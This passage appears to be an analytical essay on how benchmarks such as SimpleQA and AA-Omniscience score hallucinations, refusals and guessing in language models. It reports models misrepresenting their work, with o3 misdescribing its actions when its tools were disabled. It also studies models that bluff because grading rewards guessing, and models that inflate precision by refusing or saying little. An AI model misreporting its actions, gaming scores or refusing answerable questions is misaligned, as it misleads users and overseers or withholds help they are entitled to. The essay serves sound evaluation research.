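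"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric might still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing invented details. Some of the tests use language models as graders, which occasionally accept a wrong answer and so slightly raise the average score for bluffing.

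Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem with SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of about 4,000 short factual questions on varied subjects. The table adds results from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card for three other models. For those three, the "No answer" column is what remains after subtracting right and wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right share of attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
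| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 58% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 26% |

o4-mini is two points more accurate than the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. The newer model declined 51 more questions in every 100, which avoided 49 wrong answers and lost only two right ones. Declining helped much less on PersonQA, where o1 gave 29 fewer answers than o3, avoiding 17 errors but losing 12 right answers.

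Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy under such grading, but they report no experiment on how strongly leaderboards influence developers. Their own example shows that a developer can produce a more cautious model even though most leaderboards penalize caution. Still, a company that wants to advertise the highest accuracy has a reason not to produce one, even if nobody wants models to invent facts.

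### Putting a price on wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in advance how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. For a model whose answer has a probability q of being right,

expected score = q − (1 − q) × t ÷ (1 − t).

This expected score is positive only when q is greater than t, so the model gains by answering only when its confidence is above the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and one with a 60% chance has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

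The scores for models A and B show how much the penalty matters:

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 points | 60 | 45 |
| 50% | 1 point | 20 | 40 |
| 75% | 3 points | −60 | 30 |
| 90% | 9 points | −300 | 0 |

The two models tie at a threshold of 30%, which is also the share of A's 50 extra answers that were correct. At 90%, B scores no higher than a model that refuses everything.

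In this table neither model changes its behavior with the threshold, but Kalai and colleagues want models to adapt. A model that knows the rule should answer freely at 0% and rarely at 90%, and a researcher can check whether its errors fall as the threshold rises. If the test doesn't state a threshold, a cautious model and a bold one can each score best under some penalty, so the ranking depends on which penalty the researcher chooses. Some entrance exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have also deducted points for wrong answers and told students so.

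Kalai and colleagues also want this rule in the main tests of coding and reasoning, because they doubt that a few specialized hallucination tests can outweigh hundreds of tests that reward guessing. They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but consider this impractical because harm varies with the use and the user. A rough version seems feasible for biographies. A researcher could require 50% confidence for a birthplace and 99% for a criminal conviction, and deduct 99 points for a wrong statement about a conviction.

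Applying the rule to whole biographies is harder. Under Kalai and colleagues' framework, any answer containing a falsehood can count as an error, but they note that degrees of error would be more natural. A researcher could instead score each statement separately. At the 75% threshold, the earlier biography of Maren Tolvik, with four supported statements and two unsupported ones, would score 4 − 2 × 3 = −2. This scoring would also need a filter against padding, such as CORE.

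### How AA-Omniscience scores refusals

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, already subtracts points for wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its test of 6,000 difficult questions on subjects including law, health, business and software. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The prompt tells each model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but it doesn't state a penalty. Another language model then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies in those four groups, then

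score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a),

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a).

A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. Model A would score 20 and model B would score 40.

The hallucination rate is the share of questions answered wrongly among those the model failed to get right, not among all those it answered, so model A's rate would be 100% and model B's 9%. On this definition, the PersonQA figures would be about 30% for o1, 80% for o3 and 75% for o4-mini, and o3 would look worse than o4-mini despite being right far more often. Anyone comparing hallucination rates from two tests should therefore check what each rate is divided by.

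When Jackson and colleagues published the test in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the best accuracy, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about half of all questions wrongly.

Scores have since risen a great deal. In September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's Argon scored 42 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 43, with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer. Argon had an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15%, so it was wrong on about 8% of all questions. Astra had an accuracy of 63% and a hallucination rate of 51%, so it was wrong on about 19%. The near tie depends on the size of the penalty. With a half-point penalty, Astra would lead by about 54 to 46, and with a three-point penalty, Argon would lead by about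 28 to 6.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, dates from October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy. At the start of November, a different model led on each measure:

- Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest overall score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.
- Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%.
- Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

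Argon's hallucination rate had been 15% on the older version, so this measure, like a biography score, depends on which questions the researcher picks.

The company's general ranking of models now takes refusals into account too, which partly addresses Kalai and colleagues' complaint about mainstream leaderboards. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the avoidance of hallucinations 5%. Under these weights, model A would earn 6 points from this part of the ranking, model B about 9, and a model that refused every question 5.

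### Looking accurate by saying little

Those 5 points for a model that never answers show the opposite danger. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would have scored zero on their test and ranked fourth out of 36. The most cautious model they tested still attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a later version of the test could deduct half a point for a wrong answer. A model that was right half the time would then score 25 and no longer tie with one that always refused.

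A low hallucination rate can reflect refusals rather than knowledge. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A model that small can't store many of the answers, so it must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly, which was probably most of the test. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-nano had a lower error rate than gpt-5-thinking, but it gave only a fifth as many right answers, and nearly three-quarters of its answers were wrong.

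Models can also score better on biographies by saying less. Claude 3 Haiku led on descriptions of people because it declined harder names, and one training method raised precision by cutting biographies to an average of three words. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* points out that methods that delete doubtful claims tend to count an empty answer as free of errors.

Bang and colleagues dealt with this by testing for both faults. They asked short questions whose answers were in Wikipedia, so every refusal counted against the model. In a separate test, they asked about invented things, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica", for which declining was the right response. The models they tested are old, but the results show why both tests are necessary.

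| Model | Refused real questions | Right, of all real questions | Wrong, when it answered | Went along with invented subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 53% | 45% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 32% | 27% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64% | 18% | 51% | 40% |

Llama's frequent refusals had some value. It made fewer errors when it answered and seldom accepted an invented subject as real, but it gave far fewer right answers than GPT-4o. Haiku refused even more of the real questions, yet it was still wrong about half the time when it answered, and it accepted invented subjects almost as often as GPT-4o did. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a model can detect gaps in its knowledge.

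A model's refusal rate on short questions doesn't predict how often it will refuse a biography prompt. When Bang and colleagues asked for long answers about Wikipedia subjects, Llama and Haiku each declined only about 9% of the time, perhaps because a model can leave facts it lacks out of a long answer.

Precision scores don't measure what is lost when a model refuses to answer. Someone who asks about a head of state can easily find another source, but someone researching a minor botanist may have few. A model that declines most questions about obscure people therefore mainly disadvantages the people and places that already get the least coverage. Researchers could show this by reporting right, wrong and declined answers separately for each level of fame, and by comparing models on the people they all answered questions about.

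### Unknown, private and same-named people

When a model has no information about a person, its answer should state that and not include guesses based on the name. The answer also shouldn't claim that the person doesn't exist, because most real people are missing from the training text.

A model with only partial information about a person should write something between a refusal and a full biography. Kalai and colleagues list hedging, leaving out details and asking questions as ways to express uncertainty, and contrast a bluff such as "September 30" with the vaguer "Sometime in autumn". If a model can state with confidence only that Tolvik was a Norwegian botanist born around 1930, it should write that and stop. A grader expecting an exact year may give no credit for this. AA-Omniscience's grading instructions classify a reply as not attempted if it contains a statement of ignorance followed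 by two possible names, one of them correct. That seems fair for a short question, but in a biography a clearly marked guess could still help the reader.

Refusals about private people are harder to interpret, because a model may refuse for privacy reasons rather than from ignorance. OpenAI filters training data to reduce the amount of personal information and tests whether its models decline requests for sensitive personal data. On these tests, o3 and o4-mini behaved as OpenAI's policy required at least 99% of the time. If a model declines to give a private person's home address, a scorer shouldn't treat that as a failure of knowledge. Biography tests mostly avoid the problem by using people with Wikipedia articles, but some of those people are barely public, such as the victim of a well-known crime. Counting "I don't know" and "I can't share that" separately would help.

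When people share a name, the best answer depends on how much detail the prompt gives. A bare request for a biography of Dick Hanley could mean the swimmer or the football figure, so the model should ask which one or write two clearly separated biographies. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, which say that asking for clarification is better than giving a confident answer that may be wrong. Their mathematical framework does not cover such cases, because whether an answer counts as an error depends only on the prompt and the response, not on what the user had in mind. Under AA-Omniscience's rules, a reply that asks for more context scores zero, the same as "I don't know".

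A researcher can avoid penalizing sensible clarifying questions by adding a description to the prompt to identify the person, such as "the swimmer Dick Hanley". To test how models handle ambiguous names, the researcher would instead leave out the description and answer any clarifying question before scoring the biography.

### Refusals when the model can search

A model with web access can look up unfamiliar people, so a refusal about anyone with a Wikipedia article is usually a failure to search properly. Recognizing when it lacks an answer still helps the model decide whether to search. Jackson and colleagues argue that models that judge their own limits poorly will search when they needn't and fail to search when they should. They suggest that a model like Claude 4.5 Haiku, with an accuracy of only 16% but a hallucination rate of 26%, may suit software that sends hard questions to a search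 tool. They didn't test this, since AA-Omniscience gives models no tools.

Search also doesn't remove the reward for guessing. Kalai and colleagues note that if a search finds nothing conclusive and the test gives no credit for admitting it, a guess still has the higher expected score.

For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI gave models questions that required tools such as a web browser, but disabled the tools or set them to return errors. o3 misrepresented what it had done or how it had reached its answer in 61% of cases, compared with 11% for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking to admit when it couldn't complete a task, including tasks with broken tools, so the improvement may be smaller in situations unlike those in its training. Even so, the result supports the view that models admit failure more often when they are rewarded for it in training.

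If a model searches for a person with no public record, it should say that it found nothing reliable, and perhaps note where it looked. If it found pages about several people with the same name, it should say that it can't tell which of them the user means. A researcher who allows search should give credit for either reply when it is accurate, and should check the pages the model retrieved to see whether it missed an obvious source.
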